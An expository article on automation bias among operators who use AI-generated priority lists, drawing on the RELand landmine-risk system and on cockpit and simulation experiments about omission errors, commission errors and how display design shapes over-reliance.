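# Automation bias in operators who use AI priority lists, and how presentation can reduce it

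## AI priority lists and the tendency to over-trust them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It matters most in safety-critical work, where more and more decisions start from a priority list, in which an automated system ranks or scores cases by urgency or risk. The operator, who may be a pilot, a radiologist, a grid controller or a deminer, decides what to do with the list. Operators who trust a list too much overlook hazards ranked low and act on wrong alerts ranked high, sometimes with the contradicting information in front of them. The way a screen presents the list can make these errors more or less likely.

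### RELand, a priority list for landmine survey

Humanitarian demining begins with a non-technical survey, in which staff study records, interview residents and mark out areas they suspect are mined. Teams then enter those areas with detectors, dogs or machines to check whether they are mined, and clear those that are. RELand (Risk Estimation of Landmines) supports the non-technical survey. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it with the United Nations Mine Action Service and the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines, a demining organisation.

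*RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that divides a territory into 500-metre squares and scores each from 0 to 1 for the risk that it holds mines. The score draws on 70 features, including land use and the distance to past mine incidents, coca crops, roads and rivers. Mines tend to lie near earlier mines, but a model that flags only the areas around old incidents raises many false alarms there and misses mines elsewhere. The researchers therefore penalised the model during training for relying on proximity to past incidents where it is a poor guide.

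Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a square counts as hazardous. A flagged square without mines is a false alarm, and a mined square below the threshold is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. A miss can kill someone, while a false alarm wastes money and time, so it makes sense to accept a good many false alarms. But they are expensive. Half of the mined areas that teams cleared in Colombia in 2024 turned out to contain no anti-personnel mines, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025).

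Survey teams also need areas they can reach and afford to clear, which a scatter of high-scoring squares does not give them. The first version of RELand grouped neighbouring squares with similar scores into zones of low, medium and high risk. A later version, which Dulce Rubio (2024), in *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance*, sets out, also takes the budget into account. Each pair of squares i and j earns a reward

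uᵢⱼ = √(rᵢrⱼ) · e^(−λdᵢⱼ)

where r is a square's risk score, d is the distance between the two squares and λ sets how fast the reward fades with distance. A single square earns its own score. The program then looks for the set of squares with the largest total reward whose clearance costs stay within the budget. This produces compact areas, and it has a side effect that an operator ought to know about: an isolated square with a high score can drop out of the plan while a middling square next to a bad one gets in. The final map mixes danger with convenience, and anyone who reads it as a ranking of danger alone will misread it.

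Dulce Rubio and colleagues tested the scores on 15 municipalities in the Colombian department of Antioquia, where only 1.6% of squares were mined. They held back one municipality at a time, trained the model on the other 14 and compared its ranking of the held-back squares with what deminers had found. As a stand-in for current practice, they used a simple model based only on the distance to the nearest recorded mine incident. RELand ranked an average of 132 empty squares above each mined one, 42% fewer than the simple model's 227. Precision, the share of flagged squares that hold mines, averaged 29% across the range of thresholds for RELand and 17% for the simple model.

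These are good results for a hard problem, but they come from comparing two models. Nobody measured how well human surveyors, who also talk to residents, would have ranked the same squares. RELand's advantage was also uneven when researchers trained it in Antioquia and applied it to Bolívar, a department with a different pattern of conflict. It placed fewer empty squares above the mined ones than a single-feature neural network did (247 against 322), but its average precision was lower (10% against 13%).

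Dulce Rubio writes that the partner organisations wanted an interpretable model because they have to explain to communities why one area gets priority over another. The researchers built in a filter that pushes the weight of unhelpful features towards zero and shows how much the remaining ones count. This made the ranking somewhat worse. The interpretable model ranked 132 empty squares above the average mined square, compared with 107 for a neural network trained the same way without the filter. The filter can show that mine incidents within half a kilometre carry a lot of weight across the whole model, but a villager who asks about one particular field needs an explanation of that field's ranking.

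Field use of RELand began in two Colombian municipalities in August 2023. Colombian law requires people from the affected communities to do the demining, so the operators were local staff, whom Dulce Rubio had trained that May. By the end of the year they had found three mines in the area where RELand predicted many and none in the area where it predicted few, and by May 2024 they had found no more in either, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Each Year, Landmines Kill Residents of War-Torn Countries*. This outcome fits the predictions, but three mines are very few to judge by, and the comparison also depends on how hard the teams searched each area.

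In Afghanistan, the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS) worked with the Carnegie Mellon team on an adapted version of RELand. It scores whole suspected areas instead of squares, sorts them into four levels from low to very high risk, and lists the features that contributed most to each area's score (Collins, Fragniere and Dulce Rubio, 2024, in *Advancements in Mine Action*). In the validation data, 99.07% of the areas in the top-scoring tenth were contaminated. This means false alarms were rare at the top of the list, but it doesn't show how many contaminated areas ranked lower, where an operator who trusted the list would not look. By November 2024 the system had picked out 81 areas in Afghanistan for priority demining. In 2025 UNOPS's *AI innovation transforms mine action* described RELand as in use in Afghanistan and Colombia and credited it with fewer false alarms and faster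 land release in Colombia, without giving figures.

### How operators go wrong with a list

An omission error is missing a problem because an automated system did not flag it or ranked it low. A system's miss becomes an omission error only when an operator who could have caught it lets it through. Writers make this error when they overlook "form" typed for "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. In a hypothetical mine survey, a map square scores low because no one ever recorded an incident near it. A farmer tells the survey team that a cow died there in an explosion last spring, but the team still leaves the square out of its plan because the map shows it in a reassuring colour. The models that Dulce Rubio and colleagues tested had this weakness, performing worst on mines far from any recorded event.

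A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it. A driver commits one by following the satnav past a no-entry sign. In demining, it might mean sending a team to clear a high-scoring pasture even though cattle have grazed it heavily for years, which is a sign that the ground is safe.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s, in research on pilots and their computerised cockpit aids. They used it for errors of both omission and commission. In their account, people use automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information.

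Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants, as when someone stops reading their bank statements because the bank's fraud alerts have caught everything so far. An operator can be complacent for years without an accident if the system doesn't fail, so accident records alone are a poor way to detect complacency.

People can also trust a system too little and reject or ignore correct automated advice, which is called under-reliance. For example, a household whose smoke alarm often goes off for burnt toast may ignore it during a real fire. Designers who try to reduce automation bias have to watch for under-reliance, because a display that makes operators doubt everything leads them to reject correct advice too.

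The goal is calibration. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days, it should rain on about seven of them. An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability, as when a walker relies more on tomorrow's forecast than on next week's because tomorrow's is more often right. A good ranking does not guarantee calibrated scores. RELand could rank every mined square above every empty one and still produce scores that don't match the actual frequency of mines, and the ranking measures would not reveal the error. Dulce Rubio and colleagues consider it a bonus that the scores spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, because experts can then more easily read the map as a map of risk. The spread may well make the map easier to read, but it is not evidence that 70% of squares scoring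 0.7 contain mines.

The same researchers expect an interpretable model to increase trust. That would be an improvement only if operators had trusted the system less than they should.

### Other lists, and the evidence on AI tools

Operators in many fields besides demining worked from similar lists in 2025 and 2026. In radiology, triage software moves scans with a suspected stroke or brain haemorrhage to the top of the reading list. To help decide which software flaws to fix first, computer security teams use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Call screeners at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether to send an investigator. Tax authorities score returns for likely underpayment, and examiners choose which to audit from those with the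 highest scores.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review prepared with help from over 100 experts, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy that persists with new AI tools. It cites older research on conventional automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, where users overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. Later studies also found automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. For display designers, the role of the interface is the most useful finding, because it suggests that better presentation could reduce the bias.

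In one experiment, researchers gave 2,784 people an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Annotating data differs greatly from planning a mine survey, and the size of the effect may not carry over to trained staff with lives at stake. The role of effort is still worth taking seriously because designers control how much effort a correction takes. If an operator can accept a suggested area with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the experiment gives reason to expect that more bad suggestions will go uncorrected.

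Bengio and colleagues list possible remedies, such as holding people more accountable for their decisions, helping them form accurate expectations of a system, and running "reliance drills" that test whether staff depend on it too much. They add that how well these work depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting. They also point out a difficulty that no remedy removes, which is that people may hand work to an AI system because it is convenient. Making them work without it gives up some of that benefit and runs against their incentives.

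Every priority list is useful because it reduces checking, which also makes it dangerous. By August 2025, after a suspension of US funding, the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines had only one active project, according to Mine Action Review, so it has good reason to want a tool that spares it fruitless surveys. RELand would save its staff no work if they still investigated every square as thoroughly as before. But if they skip the squares with low scores, each of the system's misses becomes an omission error. The later stages of demining are unlikely to correct it, because international standards require a thorough inspection of suspected areas, and a square that the survey never marked as suspect doesn't get one.

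Dulce Rubio and colleagues ask operators always to combine the predictions with expert knowledge and other information about the area, and UNOPS also insists that AI is not replacing human expertise. This is sound policy, but it is not much help to a surveyor who has two days to assess forty squares. The surveyor cannot look into all of them and needs some way to tell which scores deserve a second look.

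## How a ranking leads an operator to miss contradicting information

A surveyor with two days for forty squares will sensibly start at the top of the list. High-scoring squares then take most of the surveyor's attention, and low-scoring ones get a quick look or none. When the surveyor opens the file on a square, they already expect an answer based on its score, and they use the records and interviews mainly to confirm it. They leave some contradicting information unread and read some without taking it in. The ranking is usually right, so nothing bad happens and the surveyor trusts it a little more next time.

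In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey present a model of automation use that starts with how ready an operator is to stop paying close attention to a particular system. That readiness depends on the system (how reliable it is and how much of the decision it takes over), the person (attitudes to technology, for instance) and the situation (workload, competing tasks, accountability). An operator who relaxes gathers less information, or processes it less carefully, and so understands the situation less well. While the system is right, this has no bad consequences, which encourages the operator to relax further. When the system is wrong, the operator makes an omission or commission error, and becomes warier after noticing it.

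In this model, complacency and most automation bias are the same problem, a withdrawal of attention. The rival explanation is that operators see the contradicting evidence but decide to trust the ranking. A display designer needs to know how often each happens, because displaying a farmer's report more prominently may help a surveyor who would otherwise not have read it, but will do little for one who read it and overruled it.

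### Attention goes where the system points

Military research on helmet-mounted displays, which draw symbols over the wearer's view of the world, shows that pointing at one thing can make people miss another. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes an experiment in which 16 people, half of them military, sat in a virtual-reality room whose walls showed hilly terrain and searched the terrain for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display pointed an arrow towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier.

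On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also appeared near a tank or a soldier, and no arrow ever pointed to it. The researchers gave it more contrast than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, who had no arrow, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank with an arrow. The arrows helped participants find mines much faster, but also drew their attention away from the most important object in the scene, which was at most 15 degrees from the one they were looking at.

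Part of this gap may come from participants stopping their search early. They could report only one object per trial, so anyone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had finished, even if a nuclear device stood beside it. Tanks and soldiers also look different, so the arrow was not the only thing that changed. Stopping early is also a danger with priority lists, because an operator who has dealt with the items at the top can easily feel that the job is done.

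In the same experiment, participants found the tanks and soldiers nearly every time, but they missed 28% of the nuclear devices even with no arrow to distract them. The devices were easier to see and mattered more, but they were rare, and people tend to overlook what they do not expect. A low rank also leads operators not to expect a hazard, so they may overlook one that is there.

Cues seem to narrow attention more when they are more reliable. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. A better system can therefore make people more likely to miss whatever it leaves out. The effect is not always equally strong. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, found that searchers with head-mounted displays followed wrong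 cues, but showed only a trend towards missing an important target that had no cue.

### A high rank becomes the starting hypothesis

A score also affects how an operator reads the evidence on a case. Researchers can study this with evidence-accumulation models, in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold and the person responds. They fit such a model to people's choices and response times to estimate what went into a decision. In *Automated decision aids*, participants worked with an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. They mostly treated the 75% aid's advice as something to consider while they judged the evidence themselves. With the 95% aid, the advice itself added directly to the build-up of evidence, and this effect was stronger in people who trusted the aid more.

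If a high rank works in the same way, an operator treats it as evidence before gathering any more. This is reasonable if the rank is informative, and a statistician would do something similar with a prior probability. But the operator may count the same evidence twice. RELand's scores draw on past mine incidents, so a surveyor who sees a high score and then finds an old incident in the records may think that two sources agree, when the score is partly based on that incident.

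### Failing to look, and looking without taking in

The best evidence on what operators do with contradicting data comes from two experiments by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid proposed a diagnosis. Students could check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. The software logged the clicks, so the researchers knew which of the necessary readings each student had opened. The students had trained for hours, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

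In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid and 14 without it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified that fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. Seven of those 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other 11 had opened all of those readings and still followed the aid.

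Students who caught the error spent far longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, as people do when a number does not fit. Those who missed it took no longer than usual. This suggests that they kept following the checking routine they had learned but had stopped paying attention to what the readings showed, which Manzey and colleagues called "looking-but-not-seeing."

Judging by the viewing times alone, some students could have noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it. The second experiment therefore tested 88 students, and the researchers stopped each student's simulation as soon as he or she had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Of the 11 who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly say what they had seen. Three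 of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the flow on their screens had been much lower. (Pilots in simulators have also remembered evidence that was never there.) Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

Eleven errors is a small sample, and the questions tested memory, which can change after a decision. A student might have seen the low flow, accepted the diagnosis and then misremembered the flow as one that fitted it. Still, among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. This result and the viewing times from the first experiment are good evidence that attention was the main problem in this task.

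Operators may be more likely to notice contradicting information and deliberately side with the aid when that information is less clear. The readings in the simulation contradicted the aid beyond doubt, so a student who took them in had little reason to side with it. A surveyor who hears a second-hand story about a dead cow has to weigh it against a score based on 70 features, and can pay full attention to the story and still choose the score.

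*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people do not consult evidence that contradicts the system, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. It describes the fault in weak bias as negligence and the fault in strong bias as handing over judgement without justification. The four students who looked at the readings without taking them in fit neither description well, because they consulted the evidence but were not aware of what it showed. This matters in practice because many organisations monitor checking by logging whether staff opened a file. Such a log would have revealed the six students who skipped readings, but not the four who failed to absorb them.

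### What uneventful experience does

Students who saw one wrong diagnosis at the start of their session were much less likely to accept another at the end. Of the 88 students, 44 had seen an earlier wrong diagnosis, and two of them accepted the final one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

The effect on checking also lasted longer than the effect on trust. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), the first report of the same experiment, estimated that students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to recover the trust they had lost through one early failure. Yet their checking stayed nearly complete as their trust returned. In the longer sessions they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen the aid fail. Asking operators how much they trust a system may therefore not reveal how carefully they check it.

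These results support only part of Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop. Trust did rise while the aid kept being right, as the model predicts. But students did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one (five of 44) than those who had seen five (six of 44). The sessions lasted a few hours, whereas operators at work may use the same system for years, so the loop may need more time to appear. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, link over-reliance to long periods of working with highly reliable automation before its first failure. So far, the experimental evidence that people are careless when they have never seen a system fail is stronger than the evidence that each further success makes them more careless.

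Errors in a priority list are harder to notice than errors in the simulation, where a student who ordered the wrong repair could see that the alarm stayed red. When a list ranks a hazard too low and nobody checks it, no alarm shows the mistake. The operator may go on believing that the list has never failed when it has already failed several times.

### An invented example with 1,000 records

An invented example shows how these habits affect the number of hazards found. Suppose 20 of an operator's 1,000 records describe real hazards. Without a list, the operator finds 14 of them, or 70%. An AI system then ranks the records and places 17 of the hazards in its top 100. The operator reads these 100 records carefully and finds 95% of those 17, an average of 16.15.

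The remaining three hazards are among the other 900 records. If the operator searches these as well as before and finds 70% of the hazards, that adds 2.1, for a total of 18.25. If the operator relaxes and finds only 20%, that adds 0.6, for a total of 16.75. The list helps in both cases, and an operator who relaxes finds only 1.5 fewer hazards.

Suppose conditions change, for example because the fighting has moved to a different kind of terrain, and the system has not learned the new pattern. Only 11 hazards rank in the top 100, and the other nine rank lower.

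| | Found in the top 100 | Found among the other 900 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | – | – | 14 |
| 17 hazards in top 100, 70% of the rest found | 16.15 | 2.1 | 18.25 |
| 17 hazards in top 100, 20% of the rest found | 16.15 | 0.6 | 16.75 |
| 11 hazards in top 100, 70% of the rest found | 10.45 | 6.3 | 16.75 |
| 11 hazards in top 100, 20% of the rest found | 10.45 | 1.8 | 12.25 |

An operator who kept searching the low ranks still finds more hazards than the 14 found without a list, but one who relaxed finds only 12.25. The operator who relaxed now finds 4.5 fewer hazards than the one who kept searching, a difference three times as large as before.

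With k hazards in the top 100, the relaxed operator finds 0.95k + 0.2(20 − k), or 4 + 0.75k. When k is 13 or less, this is fewer than the 14 found without a list. The operator who keeps searching finds 14 + 0.25k, so even a bad ranking never leaves them worse off than having no list. This assumes that reading the top records more carefully takes no time from the rest, which is generous for a tool meant to save time.

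The relaxed operator also has no easy way to notice the change. Fewer hazards turn up in the top 100, but that could just as well mean there are fewer hazards overall.

### Can it be rational to check so little?

While the list works well, it is hard to call an operator careless for reading only the top 100, because that operator finds about 16 hazards, two more than without the list, while reading a tenth as much.

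Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised an objection of this kind in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Nobody can watch everything at once, so even an ideal operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails, and a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would check the system, which may be only rarely if the system is very reliable, and then show that the real operator checked less often.

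The argument is easy to put into numbers. A check is worth making when

p · q · L > c

where p is the probability that a low-ranked record hides a hazard, q is the probability that a careful reading reveals it, L is the loss from missing it and c is the cost of the reading. In the invented example q is 0.7, and p is 3 in 900 while the list works well. The operator would have to read about 430 low-ranked records for each hazard found. After conditions change, p rises to 9 in 900, and the figure drops to about 140. If missing a hazard is as bad as having to read 300 extra records, it makes sense to skip the low ranks at first, and it is a mistake to do so afterwards. If it is as bad as reading 10,000, which seems closer to the truth for landmines, the operator should read everything in both cases.

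To address Moray and Inagaki's objection, Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis and measured checking against that standard. The results of the first experiment partly supported the objection. As the session went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, yet kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones, which looks like learning to check efficiently.

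However, efficiency does not explain why some students spent time opening every necessary reading but learned nothing from them. They may have been saving mental effort and clicked only because the researchers had told them to, but an ideal operator would have either read the numbers or left them unopened.

The more serious problem with the objection is that it assumes the operator knows p. Someone who no longer reads low-ranked records cannot find out that hazards among them have become three times as common. A rational operator would therefore keep checking some of these records to learn how many hazards the list misses, even when each check is unlikely to be worth the effort on its own. It also matters whose losses L includes. When a surveyor skips a square to save the survey time, the risk falls on any villager who later walks across it. Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore does not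 justify leaving low-ranked records unchecked, though they are right that researchers should not infer complacency from misses alone, and the same applies to managers.

### Workload, time pressure and expertise

A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as reading electrocardiograms or scans for cancer. Researchers had long attributed the bias mainly to dividing attention among several tasks. The students in the simulation did have other tasks, such as recording carbon dioxide levels every minute. Taking other duties away from an operator may help, but it will not remove the problem.

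The effort a check requires also affects whether operators complete it. Students in the first experiment completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. The drop was concentrated among students whose aid would carry out the repair for them. They usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions. Effort may matter more than beliefs about computers. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting information was easy to reach. When it was harder to obtain, vigilance and effort mattered more.

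Time pressure makes decisions worse, and a decision aid does not automatically make up for it. In the experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, automated advice reduced the harm only when people received it after making their own assessment. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so they must also have rejected good advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that users of language models tend to accept answers without checking them when a task demands more time or mental capacity than they have.

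Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias when an unreasonable workload leaves an operator no chance to check. That is fair to the operator, who should not be blamed for a staffing decision. But the hazard is the same, so anyone evaluating a display should count these misses too.

Participants in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) checked the aid more carefully when they were short of sleep, although fatigue might seem an obvious risk factor. Perhaps they knew they were tired and compensated. They also knew that researchers were watching, so the finding may not apply to operators at the end of a week of night shifts.

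Findings on expertise also differ. Wrong AI advice on mammograms made radiologists at every level less accurate, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow it. Among pilots, however, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that the more experienced ones made more omission errors. These results may be compatible, because knowledge of mammograms helps a radiologist see that a suggestion is wrong, while years of flying with dependable automation may teach a pilot to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. A veteran surveyor who is new to a priority list has the relevant knowledge and has not yet learned to rely on the list in this way, but could start to after using it for a few years without problems.

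## Evidence from cockpits and flight planning

The finding that experienced pilots made more omission errors comes from a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues. They tested professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots knew the equipment well and were doing something close to their ordinary work, so inexperience does not explain their errors.

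### A false fire message

The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At some points the automation failed silently, so a pilot who relied on it would miss something. At another, the engine display showed a false fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, according to the trade publication Aviation Today. Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

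According to *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), pilots explained their decision to shut the engine down by recalling several other indicators that had confirmed the fire, but those indicators had not been there. The same false recall, which the researchers called phantom memory, occurred in a second simulator study, published in 2001. A pilot in doubt might reasonably obey the message anyway, since a fire can destroy an aircraft and a needless shutdown usually does much less harm, but the pilots did not give this as their reason.

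The students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow after accepting a wrong diagnosis made the same kind of mistake. Incident investigators therefore need a record of what the screen showed, because an honest operator may describe evidence that never appeared. Surveys can also mislead. These pilots could state a sensible rule for handling fire messages, so a survey would have revealed no problem.

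The researchers also tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data, and it may exist only because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Organisations therefore can't assume that reminding staff who is responsible will reduce errors.

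Pilots have also overlooked contradictions on real flights, with fatal results. Before an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg, its crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in a different mode, in which the setting "-33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. No automated system had given the crew false advice, but the cockpit display looks much the same in either mode, so the dangerous descent looked like a normal one.

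### An automatic checklist after a bird strike

The fire-message study did not compare pilots with and without the automation, so it can't show how many would have shut the engine down anyway. An earlier NASA simulation compared crews with different kinds of support. Mosier's chapter on expert decision-making describes the scenario. A two-engine airliner takes off from San Francisco after a warning about birds near the end of the runway. The fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly, a fire message appears, and a checklist opens automatically with instructions to shut that engine down. But the engine readings indicate that the left engine has faltered and recovered while the right one is rapidly getting worse, which the electronic aids don't show. A crew that follows the checklist is left with only the failing engine.

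Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper one. These percentages probably represent very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same simulation, in which twelve crews from one airline flew a four-leg trip. It compared a paper checklist, an electronic one on which the crew had to acknowledge each step, and one that marked completed steps by itself. If four crews used each type, three crews with the automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with one crew with the paper checklist. Even if the checklists made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

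The result is still plausible, because a crew with a paper checklist has to decide what is wrong before it can turn to the right page, whereas the automatic checklist opens with the diagnosis already made. NASA had good reason to try something new, since investigators had cited improper use of checklists in several recent accidents. But Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warn that a system that tracks skipped items may solve some problems and create others.

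### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made a cleaner comparison in a study published in 1999, with 80 students and a much simpler simulation. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to respond and what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

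Each student faced 100 events over eight sessions of about eight minutes. The aid gave no prompt for six of these events, and students with the aid missed 41% of the six, compared with 3% for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

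They did so without thinking especially highly of the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. Students who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, they filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just noticed themselves doing.

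Overall, the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it raised the share of correct responses from 82% to 94%, or by about 13 percentage points before rounding. On the 12 where it failed, the totals imply a drop from 99% to 47%, or about 52 points. If the aid fails on a fraction f of events, it does more harm than good when

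52f > 13(1 − f)

which is true once f exceeds 0.2. In the experiment f was 0.12. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably become warier of an aid that failed one time in five. But it shows how an aid can improve the average result while making operators far worse at the cases it gets wrong. A manager who looks only at total performance would see the improvement and miss the new errors.

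The students were not pilots, and a missed gauge had no consequences, so the exact error rates may not carry over to a real cockpit. Checking was also unusually easy, since they only had to glance at an instrument they knew to be accurate.

### A second person, training and prompts

Airliners have two pilots, and Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first misses. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They did the same kind of task, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Both members of a pair had to watch for events, but the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

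The experiment also tested training and an on-screen prompt. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

| Measure | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
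| Second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| "Verify" beside each instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Telling students they must verify | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Training about automation bias | No significant effect | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 |

Training about the bias was the only measure that worked, and it reduced only commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction. The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Training may not have reduced omission errors because, when a system fails silently, nothing on the screen reminds operators of the warning, and they have to keep checking unprompted.

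The failure of the "Verify" prompt is easier to understand. It appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so students could not use it to decide which ones to check. A priority list with the same warning on every row has the same weakness.

In the crew study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either error. Two-person crews of professional pilots also made these errors in a companion NASA study, but it had no lone pilots for comparison. People often make less effort when they share a task. That tendency and the multiplication problems may each have cancelled the benefit of a second observer. A colleague with no other task might catch more, but few workplaces can spare one.

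### How a suggested route shaped the search

The aids in these experiments gave one message at a time, and each message was right or wrong. An operator with a priority list must choose among many options, and can also go wrong by considering too few of them or comparing them badly. The closest case in aviation is flight planning. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown on average 9,300 hours as commercial pilots.

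The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of the planning tool. All the pilots had a map with current and forecast weather, along with figures for turbulence, fuel and arrival time. In the simplest version, pilots drew a route point by point and the computer calculated its fuel use and timing. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The third had all these functions and also suggested a route as soon as the case began, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

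A known weakness of the route finder was that it treated the forecast as certain. It would send an aircraft close to a storm's expected position without allowing for the chance that the storm would move differently.

| Pilots out of 10 who | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Saw a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the computer's route (case 1) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Took the more efficient northern direction (case 2) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
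| Took the computer's poor eastern route (case 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Took the northern route (case 4) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north around it. Ten drew their own routes, and most of these stayed further from the storm than the computer's route did. The other 20 could get a route from the computer, and 18 of them accepted it. Four of the ten who drew their own routes had also worked out a route to the south, but none of the other 20 had.

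Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what pilots had to do on the screen. Pilots who drew their own route had to decide where to turn back towards the destination, and they zoomed in to choose the next point. On the closer view, they saw that an early turn would pass near the forecast storm, and they began to wonder aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Nearly all the pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. They had the same weather data but didn't have to make the decision that would have led them to consider the forecast's uncertainty.

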